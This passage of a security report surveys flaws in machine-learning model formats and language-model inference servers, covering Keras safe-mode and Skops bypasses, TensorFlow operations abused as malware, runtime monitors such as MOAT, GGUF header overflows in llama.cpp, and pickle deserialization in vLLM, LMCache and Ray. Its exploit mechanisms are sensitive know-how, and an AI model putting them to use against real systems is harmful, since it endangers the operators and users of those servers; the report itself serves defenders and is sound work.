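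By December 2025 Unit 42 had found no attacks that used these flaws, and all three libraries had fixes. Hydra's developers added a list of forbidden names, which an attacker can easily evade because Python often makes the same function available under several names. NVIDIA's fix is stronger because it looks up the function, then checks which module it really comes from.

### Keras's safe mode

Formats that hold only weights leave the user to get the model's code elsewhere. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025), presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026, compares how five frameworks deal with this.

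| Framework | More restricted options | Options that can run arbitrary code |
|---|---|---|
| Keras | Safe mode, or weights only | Safe mode off |
| TensorFlow | Training checkpoints, which hold only weights | SavedModel |
| PyTorch | `weights_only=True` | `weights_only=False` |
| scikit-learn | Skops or ONNX | Pickle and formats based on it |
| XGBoost | JSON | Pickle, used to keep all the training settings |

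Keras's safe mode and Skops, a format for scikit-learn models, were supposed to let users load a complete model without running malicious code. A Keras file describes the model's layers in JSON. Lambda layers can contain Python code, so safe mode refuses to load them. Skops lists any unfamiliar types in a file for the user to approve.

The researchers, at the Politecnico di Milano, read the source code of both and found six ways to run code. Several weeks after the flaws became public, they uploaded an example of each to Hugging Face with its permission. Hugging Face was the only hub they studied that documented any scanning. The other four were Kaggle, PyTorch Hub, TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub.

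| Test file | How it gets past the restriction | Hugging Face's label |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, first flaw | Names an ordinary Python function as a layer | Unsafe |
| Keras, second flaw | Calls Keras's own functions to turn safe mode off | None: one scanner never finished |
| Keras, third flaw | Uses an older file format, for which Keras ignored safe mode | Unsafe |
| Skops, first flaw | Reaches dangerous functions through the attributes of a trusted object | Safe |
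| Skops, second flaw | Shows the user one function name and calls another | Safe |
| Skops, third flaw | Makes Skops fall back to a pickle-based loader | Unsafe |
| Harmless Lambda layer | Does nothing | Unsafe |

None of the scanners could read Skops files, so the two "Safe" labels meant only that no scanner had found a problem. PickleScan relied on the file extension, so it caught a malicious pickle with a `.pkl` extension but reported the same file as "not a pickle" when the extension was `.skops`.

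The second Keras flaw resembles return-to-libc, an attack that bypassed W^X by reusing a program's own code. After the first report, Keras's developers limited model files to functions from trusted modules, mostly Keras itself, but the researchers found functions in those modules that they could use in an attack.

Both development teams fixed the flaws, but fixes reach users slowly. In the three weeks after the release that fixed the first Keras flaw, users downloaded one 2023 version about 1.1 million times and another about 900,000 times.

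### What practitioners believe

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed 62 people, 53 of whom had loaded or shared models. Participants saw short programs that loaded a shared model and rated their comfort with each from 1 to 10.

| Program | Average comfort | Worried about arbitrary code |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=False` | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
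| PyTorch, `weights_only=True` | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

Four of the eight people who still worried about safe mode were security specialists. Thirty-nine of the 53 said a hub with scanners would make them more comfortable.

The sample is small, and the researchers recruited it through social media and their own contacts, so the percentages may not hold for practitioners generally. But the difference between the two Keras programs is large enough to be convincing. Some of the added comfort was justified, because safe mode does block the simplest attack. The names may also matter, since "weights only" had a smaller effect on comfort than "safe mode", and it describes what the option does rather than implying that it is safe.

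### Signed models

A publisher can sign a model by computing a cryptographic hash of its files and signing the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the files came from that publisher and haven't changed since it signed them. Digregorio and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal by Meiklejohn and colleagues for cryptographic protections of this kind.

A signature would expose a Sleepy Pickle payload that someone added to a trusted model on its way to the user. A signature would not have stopped the reverse shell on Hugging Face. The attacker published that file and could have signed it, so signing helps only if users have decided whose models to trust.

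A signature also protects only the files it covers. Trail of Bits points out that the payload can be in any other pickle the victim loads alongside the model, and the Hydra attacks can use the configuration file. A useful signature would therefore have to cover the weights, the configuration and any code supplied with them.

### Attacks that use only a framework's own operations

TensorFlow's SavedModel format stores a graph of operations, such as multiplications and additions, rather than pickled Python code. TensorFlow carries out these operations when the model receives an input. However, some operations read files, write files or use the network. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker can build malware from such operations, and called the technique TensorAbuse.

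The researchers built four attacks. One sends a private file to the attacker, and another reveals the victim's network address. A third plants a Python file that runs when a program later imports a common library. The fourth adds the attacker's key to the keys allowed to log in to the machine.

Scanners can flag operations with obvious names, such as ReadFile, so Nabeel and Starov (2025) looked for less obvious ones in *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*. They used a language model to search TensorFlow's source code for operations that stay in a saved model and can read or write files or send or receive data, then checked the results by hand. An operation for loading fixed-length training records can read any file one byte at a time. A printing operation can append text to a file, and a debugging operation can send data to another computer.

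Forbidding these operations would also block legitimate models. In Ali and Case's tests, two scanners flagged some of the TensorAbuse models but gave identical warnings for harmless models that contained the same operations. As in a data-only attack, the attacker uses permitted operations in a permitted order, and only the file names and network addresses are suspicious.

### Watching what a model does

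Those file names and addresses become visible when the model runs. In June 2026 the Milan group published *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026), which describes MOAT, a method that monitors for them. MOAT relies on the observation that models need very little from the computer around them. An image classifier doesn't need to read stored passwords, for example, whereas a text editor may have good reason to open almost any file.

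MOAT divides a model's life into loading, inference (answering requests) and training. For each framework and phase, it has a list of permitted actions. A PyTorch model that is loading, for example, may read its own folder and the Python installation, and write to certain temporary files. The group's implementation, RE-MOAT, covers loading and inference and works as follows:

1. It imports the framework and completes other preparations, so that their activity doesn't get mixed up with the model's.
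2. It sends a signal that starts the monitoring, then loads the model or gives it an input.
3. It intercepts every system call, a request from the program to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network.
4. It translates each call into an action and logs any action that is not on the list for that phase.

The group built the lists by running 600 harmless models it had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, and checking each new action by hand. Each list has 4 to 21 entries.

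RE-MOAT's developers then tested it on attacks based on eight CVEs, seven in Keras and one in PyTorch, the 2025 flaw in the restricted loader. They used each flaw to carry out all four TensorAbuse attacks where the flaw allowed it, which produced 23 test files. They added Zhu and colleagues' four original attacks and four based on a Keras flaw that was not yet public. RE-MOAT detected all 31. It had no rules for particular flaws, although its developers had discovered several of them and knew what the attacks would do.

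The group also ran RE-MOAT on 77,974 model files from Hugging Face as each one loaded. It flagged 23, and manual checks confirmed that all 23 were malicious. The researchers didn't manually check the rest, so nobody knows how many malicious files RE-MOAT missed. They had also excluded 10,815 files that needed extra software.

On the collection of pickles used to test PickleBall, RE-MOAT raised no false alarms but missed 21 of the 80 files labelled malicious. The group relabelled those 21 as harmless, which brought the miss rate from 26% to zero. Most of them only print a message. It is fair to call such files harmless to a computer, but a hub's operators would probably still want to know that a stranger's file contains code that prints messages.

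On a laptop, preparation took between 0.1 and 2.3 seconds on average and monitoring added up to 3.2 seconds, which is fast for a scanner. The group estimates that an experienced analyst could add another framework in one or two working days.

Ali and Case's tool, ModelShield, also monitors system calls, but compares them with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. Loading one model can cause thousands of calls, many of them from the framework, so the tool tags each call with the operation that triggered it. System calls are easy to misread without this information. In 2024, Casey and colleagues' tracer flagged 86 files, but 72 were false alarms caused by software that briefly opened a connection to its own machine.

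ModelShield takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model. Among 145,000 models from three hubs, it found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. Because it looks for complete patterns, it missed a model that read a sensitive file and then did nothing with it. MOAT's approach should catch that, since the file would not be on the allowlist.

Both tools observe a model only during the test, so they may miss a payload that waits for a certain date, input or time zone. The Milan group knew of no malicious models in circulation that hide from such monitoring, but Sleepy Pickle's time-zone check shows that hiding takes little code. Sleepy Pickle would probably pass RE-MOAT's loading test even when active, because changing weights in memory requires no forbidden action and the PyTorch list permits calls that read the time.

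### Is a model data or a program?

TensorFlow's security policy treats models as programs. Google's security team took the same view when Digregorio and colleagues reported the third Keras flaw. The team marked the report "Won't Fix (Infeasible)" and wrote that "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code—models are code." Keras's developers fixed the flaw anyway.

Many users expect a model to contain only data. They download it as a file, often labelled "Safe", and most want only its answers. The survey suggests that options such as safe mode strengthen this expectation.

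Each side is right about some formats. A safetensors file contains numbers and a description of them, so if loading it runs code, the fault lies in the software that handles it. XGBoost's JSON files are similar because the library already contains the fixed structure of every model. A pickle is a program by design, and a SavedModel that can open files and network connections is in effect one too. Keras's experience suggests that a model written in JSON can also act as a program if the loader turns names in the JSON into function calls. TensorFlow's warning is therefore accurate for its own format, but it doesn't follow that every format must carry the same risk.

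### Sandboxing and least privilege

Because a model may be a program, the classical defences for untrusted programs apply. A sandbox isolates a program from the rest of the machine, and least privilege gives it only the access its task requires. Both suit models well because, as MOAT's short lists show, a model can usually load and run without network access, passwords or other people's files.

Unlike a scanner, a sandbox applies the same limits every time the model runs, so an attacker gains nothing by delaying the payload until after the test. The limits must stay in place after loading, because TensorAbuse and the PyTorch flaw take effect when the model receives an input.

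Linux can enforce much of this already. Its seccomp filter blocks whole types of system call, but it can't easily distinguish a read of the model's folder from a read of a private key, so the operator also needs file permissions, or a container (an isolated environment with its own set of files) that doesn't contain the key. Stored passwords deserve particular attention because, as JFrog notes, data scientists' machines often hold credentials for their organisation's model registry, where an intruder could plant backdoors in other models.

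A sandbox protects the computer but not the model's answers. Even inside one, the Sleepy Pickle attack can change the model's weights, or record one user's data and return it to another through the service's normal replies. An operator could limit this by loading an untrusted pickle in a sandbox, copying out only the tensors as a safetensors file, and running them with architecture code from a trusted source. This would remove any functions the attack replaced but keep any altered weights, which the operator could rule out only with a clean copy for comparison or a signature from a publisher they trust.

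## 2024 to 2026: servers that run language models

An inference server loads a model and uses it to answer requests, usually over HTTP and often from several users at once.

### From one computer to a network

llama.cpp, a C++ program, runs language models on ordinary computers. Tokarev and Itach call it the most widely integrated engine of its kind, used by LM Studio, GPT4All and hundreds of smaller projects. One of its users is Ollama, a program in Go that downloads and manages models. LocalAI, also in Go, does a similar job. vLLM, mostly in Python, targets GPUs and many simultaneous users.

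Many people run such software for privacy, because their prompts stay on their own machine. By default, Ollama listens only on localhost, the address a computer uses to connect to itself, so a server with one user has little need for a password. But a team that wants to share one expensive GPU has to open the server to the network. According to threatroad's *Bleeding Llama*, shared installations often use a setting that makes Ollama accept connections on every network interface. The newsletter also cites an estimate by the security company Cyera that more than 300,000 Ollama servers are reachable from the internet.

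A model too large for one machine runs on several, which exchange tensors, cached results and commands over a network. Developers often treated this traffic as internal and left out authentication, the check on who is sending a message.

### Sixty published flaws

Sen, Longoria and Liu presented *LIMA* in August 2026 at WOOT, a conference on offensive security. The paper examines published vulnerabilities in llama.cpp, vLLM, Ollama and LocalAI. LIMA is their name for flaws that an attacker can trigger through a model file while a server loads it, before anyone types a prompt.

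The researchers chose the four servers by surveying open-source applications built on language models and noting what software these relied on. They searched the US government's vulnerability database for each server's name, read the results and kept 60 relevant entries. All three independently labelled every flaw by cause, trigger and faulty code, and discussed their disagreements until they agreed. They based the classes on patterns they found in the flaws.

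| Class | llama.cpp | vLLM | Ollama | LocalAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious model files | 12 | 2 | 11 | 0 | 25 |
| Unchecked input to the server's interface | 0 | 11 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| Unsafe deserialization between machines | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Exposed network services | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Cache poisoning and timing leaks | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Web interface | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
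| Total | 15 | 25 | 15 | 5 | 60 |

Forty-one of the 60 vulnerabilities had high or critical severity. Thirty-six came with a public demonstration, and the researchers wrote their own for the other 24. They tried to reproduce all 60 in containers and succeeded with 58. One of the other two needed timing measurements on a server shared by several customers.

Model files are the largest class, at 42% of the flaws, but not all of these flaws involve memory. A GGUF file, the format llama.cpp uses, can include a chat template, a short text that formats a conversation for the model. A library that connects Python programs to llama.cpp processed these templates without restrictions, so a template could run code. Four flaws in Ollama let attackers use a model registry or an uploaded archive to read, write or delete files elsewhere on the server, or to steal login tokens.

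### From a header field to an overflow

A GGUF file begins with the number of tensors and the number of settings. The settings follow, each with a name, a type and a value. A directory then gives every tensor's name, dimensions, data type and position in the file, and the weights come last. The loader has to process all the earlier numbers first, because they determine how much memory it requests for the weights.

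INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in llama.cpp's file-loading function. An integer overflow made the function allocate too small a heap block, and it then wrote at least 528 bytes from the file past the end of the block. A simplified loader with 32-bit sizes can overflow in the same way. llama.cpp uses larger integers, but they also wrap round to zero.

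| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The loader reads a tensor's dimensions | 512 × 8,388,607 one-byte weights | 4,294,966,784 bytes |
| It adds room for its own records | 4,294,966,784 + 1,024 | 4,294,967,808, which wraps to 512 |
| It requests memory | 512 bytes | A very small heap block |
| It copies the weights from the file | The file contains only 2,000 bytes of them | 1,488 bytes land past the block's end |

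Copying stops at the end of the file, so the attacker can set the length of the overflow by changing the file's length. The extra bytes may overwrite an object that contains pointers or, as in the two-number classifier, numbers that decide the answer. Canaries, W^X, ASLR and CFI don't protect those numbers.

An old and easy remedy is for the loader to check each calculation for overflow, or to compare the declared size with the file's actual length, since a file of a few kilobytes can't hold 4 GB of weights. In their sample of memory errors, Sen and colleagues found that developers had made very small fixes, often a single check on a header field.

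Small fixes are easy to leave incomplete, however. llama.cpp's developers repaired a similar bug in the same file in 2025, and INCIBE describes the 2026 flaw as a way around that repair, which had overlooked some areas. A memory-safe language checks the write itself, so programmers don't have to find every calculation that can go wrong, as they do when they add checks by hand.

### The same bad numbers in Go

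Ollama and LocalAI parse GGUF files in Go rather than C++, so Sen and colleagues could compare the same kind of mistake in two languages. Of the 11 parsing flaws in llama.cpp, which is written in C++, five were heap overflows and three were integer overflows in size calculations. The others were a null pointer, an out-of-bounds array access and a use of uninitialized memory. Ollama's seven parsing flaws only stopped the server or exhausted its memory. They were two divisions by zero, two unlimited memory requests and three crashes on damaged files.

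One of the group's new findings shows how Go limits the damage. A GGUF file stores the length of each piece of text as an unsigned 64-bit number. Ollama converted this to a signed integer, so a length of 2⁶³ became −9,223,372,036,854,775,808. The next line checked whether the length was greater than the size of a buffer, which a negative number never is, so Ollama tried to take a piece of the buffer with that negative length. Go's bounds check then stopped the program. llama.cpp had two flaws from similar confusion between signed and unsigned numbers, but it is written in C++, which makes no such check.

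Either result would be enough for an attacker who wanted to take the server offline, but the Go version would not let an attacker run code or change weights. Different people wrote the two parsers, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment, but the difference is what one would expect from the languages' rules.

Go doesn't prevent all memory errors. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) describes an out-of-bounds heap read in Ollama's own GGUF loader. With three HTTP requests and no password, an attacker could obtain system prompts, access keys and other users' conversations. Ordinary Go code can't read past a buffer, but a Go program can bypass the checks by calling C code or using Go's `unsafe` package. The fault was probably in such code. Ollama's developers fixed it in version 0.17.1 in February 2026.

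### Seven new flaws

Sen and colleagues built LIMAScan, a tool that tests servers for the recurring mistakes. It uses 18 handmade files, 13 of which are GGUF files with harmful header values. The tool starts a server in a container with 4 GB of memory and sends it an input. It then checks whether the server has exited, stopped responding, logged a crash or returned private data. The 33 tests took 245 seconds and revealed seven new flaws.

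| Server | Input | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Text length of 2⁶³ in a GGUF file | Crash |
| Ollama | Array length of 2⁶³ in a GGUF file | Crash |
| LocalAI | GGUF header with a count of 4,294,967,295 settings | Runs out of memory |
| LocalAI | Model configuration that names a system command | Runs the command |
| LocalAI | Model configuration with an expression in its chat template | Reveals environment variables, which may include access keys |
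| llama.cpp | Grammar with 50,000 nested parentheses | Crash |
| llama.cpp | Data description with 5,000 nested objects | Crash |

The most serious of these flaws is in LocalAI, which is written in Go, a memory-safe language. A model's configuration can list outside tools for the model to use, and LocalAI started whatever program the configuration named. In LocalAI's standard container, that program runs as root. Go's memory safety could not prevent this because no memory access was out of bounds.

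The inflated settings count had caused a heap overflow in llama.cpp in 2024. Its developers fixed that, and the tested version handled the file safely, but LocalAI's separate Go parser did not limit the count. Even at 16 bytes per setting, it would request 69 GB of memory.

Both llama.cpp crashes came from functions that call themselves once per level of nesting until the stack is full. Clients can send a nested grammar to restrict the form of the model's answer. A Rust version with the same recursion would also crash, so the remedy is to limit the depth. In November 2026, llama.cpp's developers fixed a related grammar bug. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this bug let anyone who could reach the server hang it and exhaust its memory.

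Like IvySyn, LIMAScan detects bugs mainly through visible failures, so it can miss bugs that don't cause them. It tested Ollama 0.17.0, the last version before the fix for the memory leak that NewMaxx describes, but didn't report that leak.

The tool also detected 13 known flaws that, according to the researchers, remained unpatched in the latest releases. Nine were in vLLM 0.8.3, which was far from current, so they are poor evidence about vLLM in 2026. OSV's *GHSA-x3m8-f7g5-qhm7* (2025) records a flaw that vLLM's developers had fixed in version 0.8.0 by March 2025, about a year before the Ollama release in the same test.

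### Pickle between machines

In the LIMA sample, all seven flaws from unsafe deserialization were in vLLM. Sen and colleagues found that vLLM used pickle for every channel between its machines or processes, including shared memory and sockets from the messaging library ZeroMQ. Pickle is a Python format in which a message can name any function for the recipient to call, so each flaw let an attacker who could reach the channel run code. Hugging Face's scanners can't catch these attacks because the pickle arrives as a network message, not as a model file.

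Network settings sometimes gave less protection than operators expected. vLLM used TCPStore, a PyTorch service that processes use to exchange information, and let operators give it a private address. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* explains that TCPStore listened on every network interface anyway and used the address only on the client side. PyTorch's developers said this was intentional, so vLLM's developers added a workaround.

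vLLM's developers left one pickle flaw in place. SecAlerts' *GHSA-9pcc-gvx5-r5wm* (2025) gives their reasons: it affected only an old engine that was off by default, few people used that engine across several machines, and the repair was "fairly invasive". They advised users to keep such systems on a secure network.

Other servers had the same flaw. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* reports that LMDeploy checked the type of an incoming message only after pickle had decoded it, when any code in the message had already run. Orca Security found a service in SGLang that accepted pickles on all network interfaces without authentication. No fix was available when Orca published its findings.

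### Which defence applies to which flaw

Sen and colleagues classify flaws by cause but don't count how many each defence would stop. The tally below is this report's estimate, inferred from the descriptions of their 21 subclasses.

| Kind of flaw | Number | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors in parsing model files | 11 | Memory-safe language or bounds checks |
| Raw memory addresses accepted over the network | 3 | Authentication, and messages that contain no addresses |
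| Crashes, hangs and exhausted resources | 19 | Limits on size, nesting, time and memory |
| Input that runs as code or as a command | 12 | Data-only message formats, and sandboxes |
| Missing access control | 11 | Authentication, and checks on file paths and on where requests come from |
| Cache collisions and timing leaks | 4 | Unpredictable hashes, and separate caches for each customer |

Eleven of the 60 flaws (18%) are parsing errors, and three more involve raw addresses, which makes 14 in total (23%). W^X, ASLR and CFI could matter only for these 14, and only if the attacker wants to run code.

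All 14 memory-corruption flaws are in llama.cpp, which has 15 flaws in total. The study describes none of the 45 flaws in the other three servers as memory corruption. This fits the comparison between the GGUF parsers, since most of the code that the three servers' developers wrote themselves is in Go or Python. Although these servers mostly avoided memory errors, some of their 45 flaws were critical.

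The count of 14 may be slightly too low. Three of the vLLM crashes happened when a C++ component received invalid rules for the format of an answer. The study classes them as crashes, but they may also be memory errors, since several OpenCV bugs labelled "crash" in 2017 were buffer overflows.

Even for llama.cpp, an operator can't assume that compiler-based defences such as canaries and CFI are present, because they depend on the options the distributor chose when compiling that copy. On Linux, a tool such as checksec can inspect the compiled program for canaries, a non-executable stack and support for ASLR.

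### What a sample of CVEs leaves out

A CVE count includes only the flaws that people looked for, found and published. Sen and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leaves out flaws fixed without an announcement. The flaw fixed in Ollama 0.17.1 could easily have been one of these, since threatroad notes that the release's list of changes didn't mention the security fix. Projects also differ in how readily they publish advisories, so vLLM's 25 entries don't mean that it is less secure than LocalAI, which has five.

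The sample seems to omit at least one relevant flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-21869* (2026) describes an out-of-bounds write in llama.cpp's web server. The server didn't check whether `n_discard`, a number taken from the user's request, was negative, and a negative value caused the error once the conversation filled the available space. The study lists llama.cpp's flaws only under model files and exposed network services, and this one fits neither class. The flaw matters because an attacker can exploit it without getting anyone to download a model.

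Later discoveries could also change the proportions. eSecurity Planet's *DEF CON 34* reports that the ten llama.cpp flaws Tokarev and Itach found include use-after-free errors, integer overflows and out-of-bounds accesses. If all ten were memory errors and none was in the original sample, the share of memory errors would rise from 14 of 60 (23%) to 24 of 70 (34%).

Finally, the tally gives each flaw the same weight, whether it lets a stranger run code on thousands of servers or slightly slows one down. Three cases that drew attention in 2026 give a better idea of what an attacker needs.

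### llama.cpp, LMCache and Ray

| | llama.cpp | LMCache | Ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-2026-137567 | CVE-2026-105192 | CVE-2025-62593 |
| Purpose of the faulty part | Splits a model's work among machines | Shares cached results among servers | Runs jobs on a group of machines |
| How an attacker reaches it | Through an open network port | Through an open network port | Through a developer's web browser |
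| Is it a memory error? | Yes | No | No |
| Does it require a login? | No | No | No |
| First fixed version | b12658 | 0.5.6 | 2.52.0 |

llama.cpp has an optional RPC server, where RPC stands for remote procedure call, a request for another machine to run a function. The RPC server performs tensor operations for a client elsewhere on the network. The client can ask for the address of a memory buffer and then use that address in later commands. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026), which reprints the US database's description, explains that an attacker could request a copy into a tensor with zero elements and give an address outside the buffer. The server skipped its bounds check for the empty tensor but still made the copy, so the attacker could write to any heap address.

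ASLR is little use here because the server reveals its addresses in normal operation. An earlier flaw in the same component had a similar cause, a skipped check when a tensor's buffer field was zero. NVD's *CVE-2026-34159* describes combining that flaw with leaked pointers as a "full ASLR bypass". Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-39909* (2026) records a use-after-free in the component, in which the server repeated a stored calculation after the client had freed the buffers that the calculation used.

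Rewriting the server in Rust wouldn't be enough if clients could still send raw addresses, because a Rust program has to switch off the language's checks to write to an address it receives as a number. A safer protocol would give each buffer an identifier that the server looks up in its own table. Even then, a server without authentication might let a stranger send wrong values through permitted commands.

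According to Faisal, the llama.cpp project had warned users in its documentation that the RPC server is "fragile and insecure" and that they should never run it on an open network. Ordinary single-machine installations don't use it. Nobody had reported an attack by 27 November, three days after the fix came out.

LMCache lets several vLLM servers share their KV caches to avoid repeating work. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that JFrog disclosed a flaw in LMCache's standalone cache server on 7 October. The server passed part of each message to pickle before checking the message's type, so one message could run code. It listened only on localhost by default, but the project's example for a group of machines opened it on every interface. LMCache's official containers also ran the program as root.

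Its developers had a fix by 16 October. According to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), they removed pickle, limited messages to a list of permitted types, set the example deployments to localhost and stopped running the containers as root. The old messages used MessagePack, a format that Sen and colleagues recommend as a replacement for pickle, but with a custom extension that contained a pickle. Changing the outer format is therefore not enough if the program still decodes a pickle inside it. OffSeq doesn't list authentication among the changes, so operators still have good reason to restrict access to the port.

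Ray distributes Python programs over many machines and is designed to run code that clients send. GitLab's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025), which reproduces the project's advisory, describes a longstanding decision not to require authentication for submitting jobs. Even a copy that listens only on localhost can be exposed to attack through the developer's browser, which runs on the same machine, can connect to localhost, and runs scripts from strangers' websites.

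Browsers normally stop a script from reading another site's data, but DNS rebinding gets around this. After the developer visits the attacker's website, the attacker points that site's domain name to the developer's own machine. The name hasn't changed, so the browser lets the site's script send requests to Ray. Ray tried to block browsers by rejecting requests whose User-Agent header, which identifies the client program, began with "Mozilla", but scripts in Firefox and Safari can change that header. The attack can also reach copies of Ray on neighbouring machines, according to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026).

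Ray's developers released the fix in November 2025. Almost nine months later, on 17 August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed the flaw as exploited and gave federal agencies three days to act, as The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports. CISA gave no details of the attacks.

No memory defence applies to Ray's flaw, because Ray worked as designed but accepted jobs from someone who shouldn't have been able to submit them. Requiring a secret token with each job request would stop a hostile web page, because its script wouldn't know the token. Ray could also check the Host header, which still contains the attacker's domain name after DNS rebinding.
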